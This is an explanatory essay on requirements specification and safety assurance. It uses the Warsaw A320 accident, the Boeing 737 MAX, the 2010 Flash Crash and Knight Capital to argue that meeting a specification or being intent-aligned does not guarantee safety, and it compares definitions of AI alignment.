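# Requirements Specification and Safety Assurance in AI Systems

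## What do engineers mean by requirement, specification, safety and assurance?

Requirements specification is the engineering work of deciding what a system is for and writing down how it must behave to serve that purpose. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with argument and evidence, that using the system will not cause unacceptable harm. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long practised both, and both now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies use AI systems in cars, hospitals and banks. People have long disputed whether an AI system that does what its developers intend is thereby safe. The dispute is hard to follow without the engineers' vocabulary, partly because people use the same words differently. AI researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025),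 while engineers of critical systems give it a narrower meaning.

### From a need to a program

The software engineer Michael Jackson explains the basic terms using the example of a lift. A requirement is a statement of what stakeholders need a system to bring about in the world. For a lift, the customer requires that when someone presses the button for a floor, the lift comes to that floor. This requirement concerns the car, the shaft and the floors, and the customer could write it down without knowing whether a computer or a human operator would run the lift.

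A computer cannot move the lift car directly. It can switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction, and read a sensor at each floor. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) calls these shared phenomena, because both the machine and the world outside it take part in them. A specification describes the behaviour a system must show to meet its requirements, and on Jackson's account it may refer only to shared phenomena. For an upward trip, it might require the machine to set the motor's direction to "up", switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at the chosen floor, and then switch the motor off. A programmer can implement this without knowing how the rest of the lift works.

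Facts about the equipment link the motor and the sensor to the car's arrival at the floor. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below floor level, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. It therefore stops a quarter of an inch short, which is good enough. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches instead, the program behaves exactly as before, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor and passengers have to step down.

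Some requirements have no specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment gives the computer no way to distinguish one passenger from another, so no program could do this unless the customer changed the lift.

### Domain assumptions, specification, requirement

Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave turned this relation into a short formula. Zave traces the work back to a joint paper called "Domain descriptions" and dates its mature form to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). The formula is:

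W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement and S is the specification. W stands for the domain assumptions, which are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does, such as the 8 inches of coasting. (Jackson's paper uses E, for environment, instead of W.) The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts W and S can deduce R from them without any further knowledge of the world. Jackson insists on entailment because the weaker reading, "if W and S then R", would be another claim about the world that might be false. Any fact about lifts that the argument depends on must therefore be in W, where people can inspect it.

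R and S describe what people want, and W describes what they assume to be true. The difference matters in practice because, as van Lamsweerde notes in *From Worlds to Machines*, a customer can weaken or trade away a requirement but not a law of physics.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives a second example from Jackson. Reverse thrust helps an aircraft slow down after landing but is especially dangerous in the air, so the designers want it to be available only on the ground.

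- R: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- W1: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- W2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

S becomes R if we replace "sending pulses" with "turning", by W1, and then "turning" with "moving on the runway", by W2. The reasoning is valid, but W2 is false. A tyre can aquaplane on a wet runway, sliding on a film of water without turning. The aircraft is then moving on the runway, but the sensors send no pulses, so the software withholds reverse thrust as S requires, and R is violated. Testing the software against S would never expose the mistake, because the mistake is in W2 rather than in the software.

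(Even R needs care. Easterbrook's own wording has reverse thrust "enabled only when" the aircraft is on the runway. Read strictly, that only forbids reverse thrust in the air, and a system that never enabled it anywhere would comply.)

Both Easterbrook and van Lamsweerde connect the example to a real accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in heavy rain, and two people died. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives a more complicated account than the textbooks do. The thrust reversers would deploy only once the shock absorbers on both main landing legs had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, wing panels that help with braking, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots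 on both sides. The crew came in fast and banked to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left leg followed nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, with 1,275 metres of runway left, and the crew could not override the lock-out.

For the reversers, then, the assumption that failed concerned weight on both legs rather than turning wheels. The textbook version has the wrong W2, but its argument still works once W2 is corrected. The textbook *Software Engineering* (section 11.2, *Reliability requirements*) describes the braking software as working to its specification, with no errors in the control system.

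The commission, however, named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The crew landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, when they could still have abandoned the landing and gone around. The commission listed the design of the braking logic among the factors that affected the crew's actions. Warsaw is good evidence that a system can meet S while R fails, and that people can get hurt when this happens, but it is weaker evidence that the gap between S and R was enough to wreck the aircraft.

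### Verification and validation

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, and validating it means checking that the specification was the right one to write. For Easterbrook, verification includes checking that the program satisfies S and that S delivers R if W holds, while validation includes checking that the developers found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the world. A computer could in principle do all of the verification if the documents were precise enough. Validation always involves judgement, because two competent people can disagree about what the customer needs or whether W is true. The reverse-thrust design passes both verification checks but fails validation at W2.

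One way to validate W is to deny one of its assumptions and look for circumstances in which the denial would be true. Van Lamsweerde describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that a rising engine speed means the driver wants to set off. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the handbrake may release when the driver wants to stay put. The search for such cases has to be deliberate because nobody designing a handbrake would naturally think of air conditioning.

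Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, think most of the danger lies in validation. They write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They attribute all of them to poor validation of requirements, sometimes with earlier mistakes in describing the environment or finding the hazards. Their main example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt with what a single faulty sensor could do. They give no count of accidents, and "all" is too strong if it includes accidents like Warsaw, where the investigators blamed the crew first. Still, their judgement about where aircraft software engineering goes wrong deserves weight.

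With machine learning, S may be incomplete or missing. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, uses "under-specificity" for the gap between what people want from an AI system and the concrete specification its developers work from. A team that trains a network on labelled X-rays has many examples and perhaps an accuracy target, but neither specifies what the network must do with the next patient's scan. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it, so W and R are undefined too, and whoever builds the application has to supply them.

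### Hazards, and the driver in the next lane

So far R has been whatever the customer wanted, but safety also concerns other people. Harm is damage to people, the environment or assets, including money. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. Risk combines the likelihood that a hazard will lead to harm with the severity of that harm. A self-driving car that moves into a lane where another car is close behind is in a hazardous condition, even if they don't collide. The risk depends on how often this leads to a collision and how severe the collisions are.

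Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, uses such a car to distinguish system requirements from safety requirements in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). One system requirement is that the car shall take the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. A safety requirement is a constraint on a system, derived from analysing its hazards, that reduces a risk. Khlaaf's example is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. This limit is mild, since a car braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes about seven seconds and 48 metres to stop.

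The system requirement doesn't mention the driver in the next lane, so a car could satisfy it on every trip by forcing its way in. The safety requirement protects that driver, but it is just as incomplete, because a car that never changed lanes would satisfy it and miss its turns. Sometimes the two requirements conflict, and the car has to drive past its turn. Including the words "at a legal speed" is also a decision, because it means the safety requirement doesn't protect a speeding driver.

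Like the lift customer's requirement, the safety requirement concerns the world outside the machine. No sensor can measure how hard another driver is about to brake, so the engineers need a specification in terms of what the car can detect, plus some assumptions. Suppose the car behind is closing at 10 metres per second and its driver takes one second to react. It closes 10 metres of the gap before braking begins, and needs another 25 metres to lose 10 metres per second at no more than 2 metres per second squared. The specification could then be that, at this closing speed, the car must not move over unless the gap is at least 35 metres. If the driver behind is tired and takes two seconds to react, only 15 metres remain, and the driver has to brake at about 3.3 metres per second squared. The car has then met its specification but broken its safety requirement, because W included the assumption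 that the driver reacts in one second.

Engineers also distinguish between errors, faults and failures, which Khlaaf defines following an international standard. An error is a human action that produces an incorrect result, or an incorrect state of the system. A fault is the form the error takes in the software. A failure occurs when the system can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. If an engineer types 25 metres where the document has 35, the slip is an error and the wrong number in the code is a fault. The fault may have no effect for months, until the car pulls out in front of someone 30 metres behind, which is a failure. The tired driver case involves no fault in the code. Whether to call it a failure depends on whether one judges the car against S or R, and the standard's wording allows either.

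### Safety, and grounds for believing in it

Khlaaf defines safety as keeping a system from having harmful or unwanted effects on the world around it. The things to protect are usually people's lives, nature and monetary assets. Because the definition includes monetary assets, a payment system that sends customers' savings to the wrong accounts is unsafe even if it injures nobody.

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". In his account, harm is traditionally physical, first to people and then to property, with psychological and environmental damage added later. He regards discrimination and misinformation as serious whether or not they count as safety issues. Purely financial loss therefore fits Khlaaf's definition better than his.

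Habli's definition also includes a threshold for risk. Complex technologies are rarely risk-free, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, to whom, and in return for what. Engineers can estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, though Habli warns that even these estimates rest on uncertain assumptions, such as how people will actually use a tool. He treats acceptability as a social question, in which the people who would bear the risk, or regulators they trust, should have a say.

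Assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system has a stated property. Safety is a fact about the system and its use, while assurance concerns what people have grounds to believe about that fact. Engineers often set out those grounds in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For example, a lane-change function might fail only once in a million uses, and its developer might have tried it 300 times without a failure. Even if those trials were a fair sample of real traffic, they would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about one in a hundred. The developer would not yet have enough evidence to claim that the function is very safe, even if it is.

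People can also have reasonable grounds for confidence and be wrong. The aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had a valid certificate of airworthiness and had completed 6,721 flight cycles, but landing on one landing gear leg could have delayed its thrust reversers on any of those flights.

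## Can a system do what was specified and still cause harm?

A system can do what was specified and still cause harm, as the locked thrust reversers at Warsaw showed. Later cases show the problem more clearly, with harm arising in two ways. Either the system behaves as its developers intended and that behaviour is dangerous in the circumstances, or the system fails to carry out the intention. Developers who check only for intent-matching (whether a system behaves as its developer or user intends) can catch the failures but will miss danger in the intention itself.

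### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, for a stated time and in stated conditions. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents involving software, thinks it is a mistake to treat reliability as a measure of safety, as engineers often do. She writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

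Railway signals show that reliability and safety are different properties. A signal that often breaks but always shows red when it does is unreliable, but its failures delay trains without endangering them. Now suppose a signal's specification requires it to turn green exactly five minutes after each train passes. The signal may do this perfectly for decades, but if a train breaks down just ahead, it will still send the next train into the back of it. Whether green is safe depends on where the trains are, not on whether the signal meets its specification. This is why Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system rather than of its components.

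Some reliability engineers only partly accept this. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, a trade article by an engineer with more than 30 years in the field, argues that reliability and safety are correlated, though it acknowledges that a reliable operation can be unsafe and a safe one unreliable. They probably are correlated, which is consistent with Leveson's claim. The reliability of a component that prevents harm, such as a lift's brake, matters a great deal because its failure is dangerous. But a system isn't necessarily safe just because its parts meet their specifications.

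### The Boeing 737 MAX

For the 737 MAX, Boeing put larger engines on an existing airliner design. The new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined Boeing's assessment of the MCAS software in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which explains how the software worked. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack reported by a single sensor rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.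 If the reported angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and MCAS repeated the command. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered it. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right one. That crew appears to have disconnected the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing's procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. They seem to have reconnected the motor shortly before the end, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

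MCAS correctly processed a false input on both flights, and Boeing had relied on pilots to deal with the consequences. Its engineers assumed that a crew would quickly recognise an unwanted MCAS command as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency with a known procedure. US guidance allowed four seconds for this. The engineers tested their assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But they did not simulate the broken sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other effects of a false reading, including airspeed and altitude warnings and a control column that shook to warn of a stall. The accident crews had to deal with all of these at once.

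In the formula W, S ⊢ R, Boeing's W included a false assumption about pilots, and Boeing had evidence against it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which one pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but apparently nobody told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Participants in a June 2016 meeting considered false sensor readings and concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign anything, partly because MCAS's effect would be small compared with that of other systems reacting to the same failure.

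MCAS violated two of Boeing's own design requirements, so the common claim that it acted exactly as designed is too simple. One requirement was that MCAS "shall not interfere with dive recovery", and the other was that it should not interact objectionably with the piloting. In 2016 a Boeing engineer assured colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty, but it did not. An ordinary software defect also played a part. A warning should have lit up whenever the two sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but it didn't work on over 80% of the fleet because the software tied it to an optional display. The committee's staff think a working warning might have led Lion Air to find the bad sensor before the fatal flight.

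The Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved both behaviour that was intended but dangerous and parts that did not work as intended. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) includes reliance on a single sensor among them. MCAS is useful evidence here because its control logic could have passed every test against its specification while the aircraft remained dangerous.

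The aircraft had also been certified, but it may not have fully complied with the regulations. The NTSB pointed to a rule that required Boeing's analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive, and Boeing had not evaluated all of them. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee's staff concluded that the regulations must therefore be inadequate. That conclusion doesn't quite follow if the aircraft didn't fully comply.

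### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff from two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and released their findings that September, as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records.

A mutual fund company wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market, so it decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. If traders had exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next.

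The program sold faster as volume rose that day, but few people wanted to hold the contracts, even though high volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers. The edited summary of the staff findings in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) describes how high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought some of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. The program finished the sale in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

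The fall spread to individual shares. Investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny or less. The exchanges cancelled these trades but let those with smaller price differences stand, so someone who had sold at half the earlier price bore the loss.

The investigators' account does not depend on any program having malfunctioned. The fund company's program sold at the rate the company had chosen. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares records of every E-mini trade that day with those from the three days before, and finds that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. These traders and the slower market-makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

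It is less clear how much of the crash the program caused. Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market, and the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55% since the morning. While prices were falling, the program sold about 35,000 of the more than 80,000 contracts sold by traders who wanted to reduce their holdings rather than trade in and out. Other researchers have blamed a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps E-mini and share prices in line. In 2015, US prosecutors also accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of manipulating the E-mini market by placing large sell orders and cancelling them. Even if something else started the fall, a program that sells faster when volume rises and ignores the price is hazardous in a market with few buyers.

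### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's accident was a failure to carry out what the company intended. Knight, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that the company had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

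Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counting to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. They did not test Power Peg again after the change.

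In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the code to eight servers missed one, and nobody checked. When trading began on 1 August, the flag started Power Peg on that server, which kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. On net, it bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones.

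Knight's staff had no procedure for such an emergency. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those too. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Checking that the system did what Knight intended would have helped a lot. In the SEC's view, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the whole event. The size of the loss also depended on Knight's safeguards for when something went wrong. No automatic control compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading.

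Knight Capital had reviewed its controls the year before the failure. According to the SEC, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the program that sent out orders malfunctioned. So even though the failure began with a simple installation error, the review had been falsely reassuring, because the controls worked as intended but didn't cover that hazard.

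### How often are requirements to blame?

These cases are famous partly because they were so bad, and they are weak evidence of how common each kind of problem is. Two older studies tried to count how often each kind occurred.

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The most common causes of the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft were differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. When software did the wrong thing in a way that affected safety, the developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement in about 60% of cases on Voyager and about 80% on Galileo.

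Lutz studied errors found late in testing, when engineers put the parts together. Programmers usually find simple coding mistakes earlier, when they test each part separately, so her sample probably overstates the share of all errors that come from requirements. It is better evidence about which errors survive ordinary testing, and those errors matter most for safety. However, she studied errors that engineers caught rather than accidents.

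In *Out of Control* (second edition, 2003), the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, assigned a primary cause to each of 34 real incidents involving industrial control systems.

| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered use | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
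| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

With only 34 incidents, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 27% to 62%, even if the sample were random. Assigning one primary cause also involves judgement, as the 737 MAX shows. Still, specification came out well ahead of design and implementation, and Knight's accident would belong in the second-largest group. The figures support the conclusion that bad requirements are a leading cause of accidents, but that maybe half or more have some other primary cause. This is weaker than the conclusion Bloomfield and Rushby draw about aircraft.

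### A standard for hazards without faults

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates safety engineering to around 1950 and describes its early methods as focused on failure. Engineers looked for parts that might break and assumed, usually without saying so, that a system working as intended was safe. Self-driving features made that assumption hard to keep, because a car can drive into danger even when every component works.

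The car industry now has separate standards for the two problems. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. Suppose the camera in a car's automatic emergency braking system mistakes a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist. The car brakes hard on a motorway and the driver behind runs into it, even though nothing has broken. In the standard's terms, the picture is a triggering condition that exposed a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, if nobody thought about pictures, or in the performance of the camera and its software. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to manage well alone.

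Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazards, engineers can improve the function or restrict where drivers may use it. A car maker might allow automatic steering only on motorways, for instance. Engineers search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and long test drives, and they keep looking after the car goes on sale. Because they can't show that they have found every hazard, they have to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

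The fund company's selling program would be a typical case for this kind of analysis. MCAS fits less neatly because each crash began with a false sensor reading, which a car engineer would treat as a malfunction and examine under ISO 26262. But the assumption about how quickly pilots would react was part of the intended design, so Boeing's engineers would have needed to consider the sensor fault and the crew's likely response together.

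### Were these only bad specifications?

A sceptic might accept these facts and still deny that meeting a specification differs from being safe. On this view, Boeing and the fund company wrote bad specifications. A complete specification would have ruled out the crashes, and any system that met it would have been safe.

If "complete" means "rules out every harm", this is true by definition, but it gives a developer no way to tell whether a particular specification is complete. Boeing had already written that MCAS must not interfere with dive recovery. To turn that requirement into rules about sensor readings and stabiliser movements, someone has to know how the sensors fail and how pilots behave when several alarms go off together. Those facts belong in W, so the completeness of a specification is limited by what its writers know about the world.

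The sceptic is right that people could have found what was missing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed attention, and Boeing's own engineer had asked the right question. The fund company had previously used programs that took account of price. Neither organisation needed unusual foresight, only someone to ask what could go wrong, follow the answer through, and have the authority to change the design. Engineers call this kind of inquiry hazard analysis. I think the sceptic's reply mostly concedes the point, since it relies on safety work to make the specification good enough.

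Hazard analysis doesn't require foreseeing every accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers usually can't predict every way a complex system might have an accident, but can prevent whole classes of accident. With MCAS, engineers didn't have to predict whether a bird or a bad repair would make a sensor go wrong. A rule that MCAS must not act when the two sensors disagree would cover both, and many causes nobody had thought of.

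*Computer trading and systemic risk* (Bloomfield and Wetherilt, 2012) compares financial markets with nuclear plants. Engineers can design protection for a reactor because they can observe its state and understand scientifically what might happen next. Markets are harder to protect because people can observe their state only in part, and experts disagree about why crashes happen. Some think there are warning signs that nobody has learned to identify yet. Others think some crashes happen with nothing beforehand to distinguish them from normal trading. If the second group is right, nobody could specify how a selling program should recognize that a crash is coming.

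Cruder protection can still work without anyone needing to know the cause of the problem. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds to stop prices from cascading further, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

Ruling out every harm is also difficult because preventing one harm can create a risk of another. If the fund company's program had refused to sell below a certain price, the company might have been left with unprotected shares in a falling market. If MCAS switches itself off when its sensors disagree, the pilots lose its help with an aircraft whose nose tends to rise. These risks may be much smaller than the ones they replace, but they aren't zero. Somebody has to choose between them, and requiring completeness is not a method for choosing.

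### Was MCAS "aligned"?

In 2026, people in the AI safety field debated online whether MCAS was an aligned system that had killed people. Many of them use "aligned" to mean intent-aligned, or trying to do what the developer or user wants. The argument for calling MCAS aligned was that it pursued its designers' goal of stopping the nose from rising too far, and that it crashed two aircraft because its information was wrong. If that argument is right, an intent-aligned system can still be unsafe.

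One objection was that MCAS isn't AI. Defenders of the example answered that Boeing could have built the same function with a neural network, and the crashes would have happened in the same way. Another objection was that the aircraft as a whole, including its sensors, clearly did not do what anyone wanted. The defenders agreed, but pointed out that an aligned AI may also depend on other equipment that fails.

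A third objection was that MCAS wasn't aligned, because Boeing's designers would have wanted it to ignore false data. The defenders used "aligned" to mean that a system tries to do what people want, while the objectors meant that it succeeds. Some participants suggested separating good intentions from the competence to carry them out. Others found the example trivial because a car would also count as aligned by the defenders' definition, and it is already well known that cars kill people.

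The objection about false data seems to me the strongest of these, and the record of the crashes supports it. At least one Boeing engineer believed that MCAS would shut down if its sensor data were faulty, and Boeing's written requirements ruled out what MCAS did to the two aircraft. The defenders also described the sensor failures as unusually bad luck, which is hard to reconcile with 216 reports of sensor trouble. The comparison with cars is somewhat persuasive too. MCAS compared a number with a threshold and moved a motor. It had no representation of what anyone wanted, so "trying" describes it only loosely. That makes MCAS a weak example of an aligned AI, but it is a good example of correct logic producing a disaster from false information, which could also happen to an AI that really was trying to help.

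## Is alignment a requirement, a safety measure or both?

The dispute over MCAS was partly about what "aligned" means and partly about how alignment relates to safety. In the paper that contains the lane-change example (March 2023, reposted June 2026), Khlaaf argues that alignment is a kind of requirement and that AI developers mistake it for safety. Part of her argument holds under any definition of alignment that a developer could test, but the rest depends on definitions that many alignment researchers would reject.

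### The argument that alignment is a requirement

Khlaaf's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A system requirement is a statement of functionality that would satisfy somebody's intent or stakeholders' needs.
2. Value alignment means designing AI systems so that people can be assured that the systems' goals and behaviour accord with human values throughout their operation.
3. Intent and stakeholders' needs are subjective human values.
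4. Value alignment is therefore a type of system requirement.
5. Safety means preventing a system from affecting its environment harmfully, whether the harm comes from the intent itself or from a failed attempt to meet it.
6. Alignment is therefore not sufficient for safety, and it is not a subset of safety either.

The step from values to requirements doesn't follow as written. If every stakeholder need is a human value, then meeting stakeholders' needs is part of acting in accordance with human values, but those values may also include things no stakeholder has asked for, such as fairness to people who will never use the system. The step is easy to repair, because "This AI should act in accordance with human values" states what somebody wants from a system, which is enough to make it a requirement.

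The repaired step is too weak to support Khlaaf's argument, because safety requirements also state what somebody wants. Her own rule that a car must not make other drivers brake hard is an example. A single part can also serve both function and safety. The brake that stops Jackson's lift at the right floor also keeps it from falling.

Khlaaf distinguishes safety requirements from other requirements by their origin. Engineers list the hazards, decide what would reduce each risk, and turn those decisions into safety requirements. "Be aligned" is therefore a safety requirement only if a hazard analysis would produce it. Khlaaf thinks many of the properties in the alignment literature are better suited to system requirements, but she doesn't apply this test to them.

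Her claim that alignment is not sufficient for safety is much more secure, for two independent reasons. A system can faithfully carry out a harmful intention, as the fund company's selling program did in the Flash Crash, or fail to carry out a harmless one, as Knight Capital's did.

Alignment is not a subset of safety, because people want many things from AI that have nothing to do with harm, such as a letter in the right tone. This doesn't rule out overlap between the two.

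### Competing definitions

Researchers in different parts of AI safety and ethics use the word "alignment" with different motives and scope, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out. Khlaaf's argument is stronger against some of these uses than others.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines alignment narrowly. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called an AI intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives rather than its knowledge or ability. In one of his examples, an AI goes out to buy apples because it wrongly believes that its user likes them, and it is still aligned even though the user prefers oranges. An aligned AI could also overlook a dangerous side effect, or build a misaligned AI by mistake.

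Alignment as Christiano defines it is not sufficient for safety. He said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that his conception of the problem leaves out, in some sense, most of what people normally worry about with AI.

Intent alignment is an odd sort of requirement. Jackson's requirements concern the world outside the machine, such as whether a lift reaches the fifth floor, but what a machine is trying to do is a fact about its internal workings. Intent alignment may make good outcomes more likely, so it looks more like a means of meeting requirements than a requirement itself.

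Supporters of the narrow definition of alignment think motives are the urgent part of the problem. They expect a well-motivated AI to help people work out what they want and to avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime. Critics reply that a well-meaning AI could still do terrible damage, for example by persuading people of mistaken moral arguments. The two sides disagree about how likely such mistakes are, but both accept that good motives don't rule them out.

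Much current research uses a plainer definition, intent-matching, on which an AI is aligned if it behaves as intended. Researchers focus on behaviour because they don't yet know whether today's models have coherent goals or values. Khlaaf's argument is strongest against this definition. The fund company's program was aligned in this sense because it sold at the rate its owner had chosen. Researchers can cover such cases by also checking whether the intended behaviour is good for society, but that check is validation, and a system can pass every test of intent-matching without it.

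*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines alignment research as research that aims to develop techniques that ensure AI systems do not cause harm. This definition makes alignment techniques safety measures, which contradicts the claim that alignment is not a subset of safety. But alignment is still not sufficient for safety because, according to Dung and Mai, every technique fails under some conditions.

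In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) treats safety as one of several aims of alignment, alongside ethics, legality and the user's intent, rather than treating alignment as a safety measure. An assistant can be aligned with its owner's wishes but not with the law. On this account, asking whether an AI is aligned only makes sense if we specify what it should be aligned with.

Baum also defines "safety" differently, as the extent to which an AI avoids harmful malfunctions in its intended and foreseeable uses. Baum says that an AI designed to attack critical infrastructure and used by terrorists may be perfectly safe, though plainly unethical, if it never malfunctions. Under Khlaaf's definition the same AI is unsafe, because the harm comes from the intent.

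Baum's choice makes sense because if safety depended on whether a system's purpose is right, engineers couldn't assess safety without first settling moral questions. For example, the makers of a missile need a word for one that won't explode in storage, whatever they think of the war in which it may be used.

However, the definition excludes too much for systems that operate among the public. The selling program in the Flash Crash didn't malfunction, so it would count as safe. Baum also gives a looser definition, under which a safe system does no harm beyond what its purpose requires. The selling program doesn't meet it, because the company had already made a sale that large more gradually. The looser definition is more useful to a safety engineer, because applying it means asking whether the job could be done with less harm.

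### Values that include not harming people

Most people's values include not hurting others. A car aligned with human values would not force its way in front of the driver in the next lane, so its alignment would already include Khlaaf's safety requirement. The definition of value alignment she quotes covers both goals and behaviour throughout a system's operation. If an AI met that definition perfectly, it is hard to see what avoidable harm it could still do.

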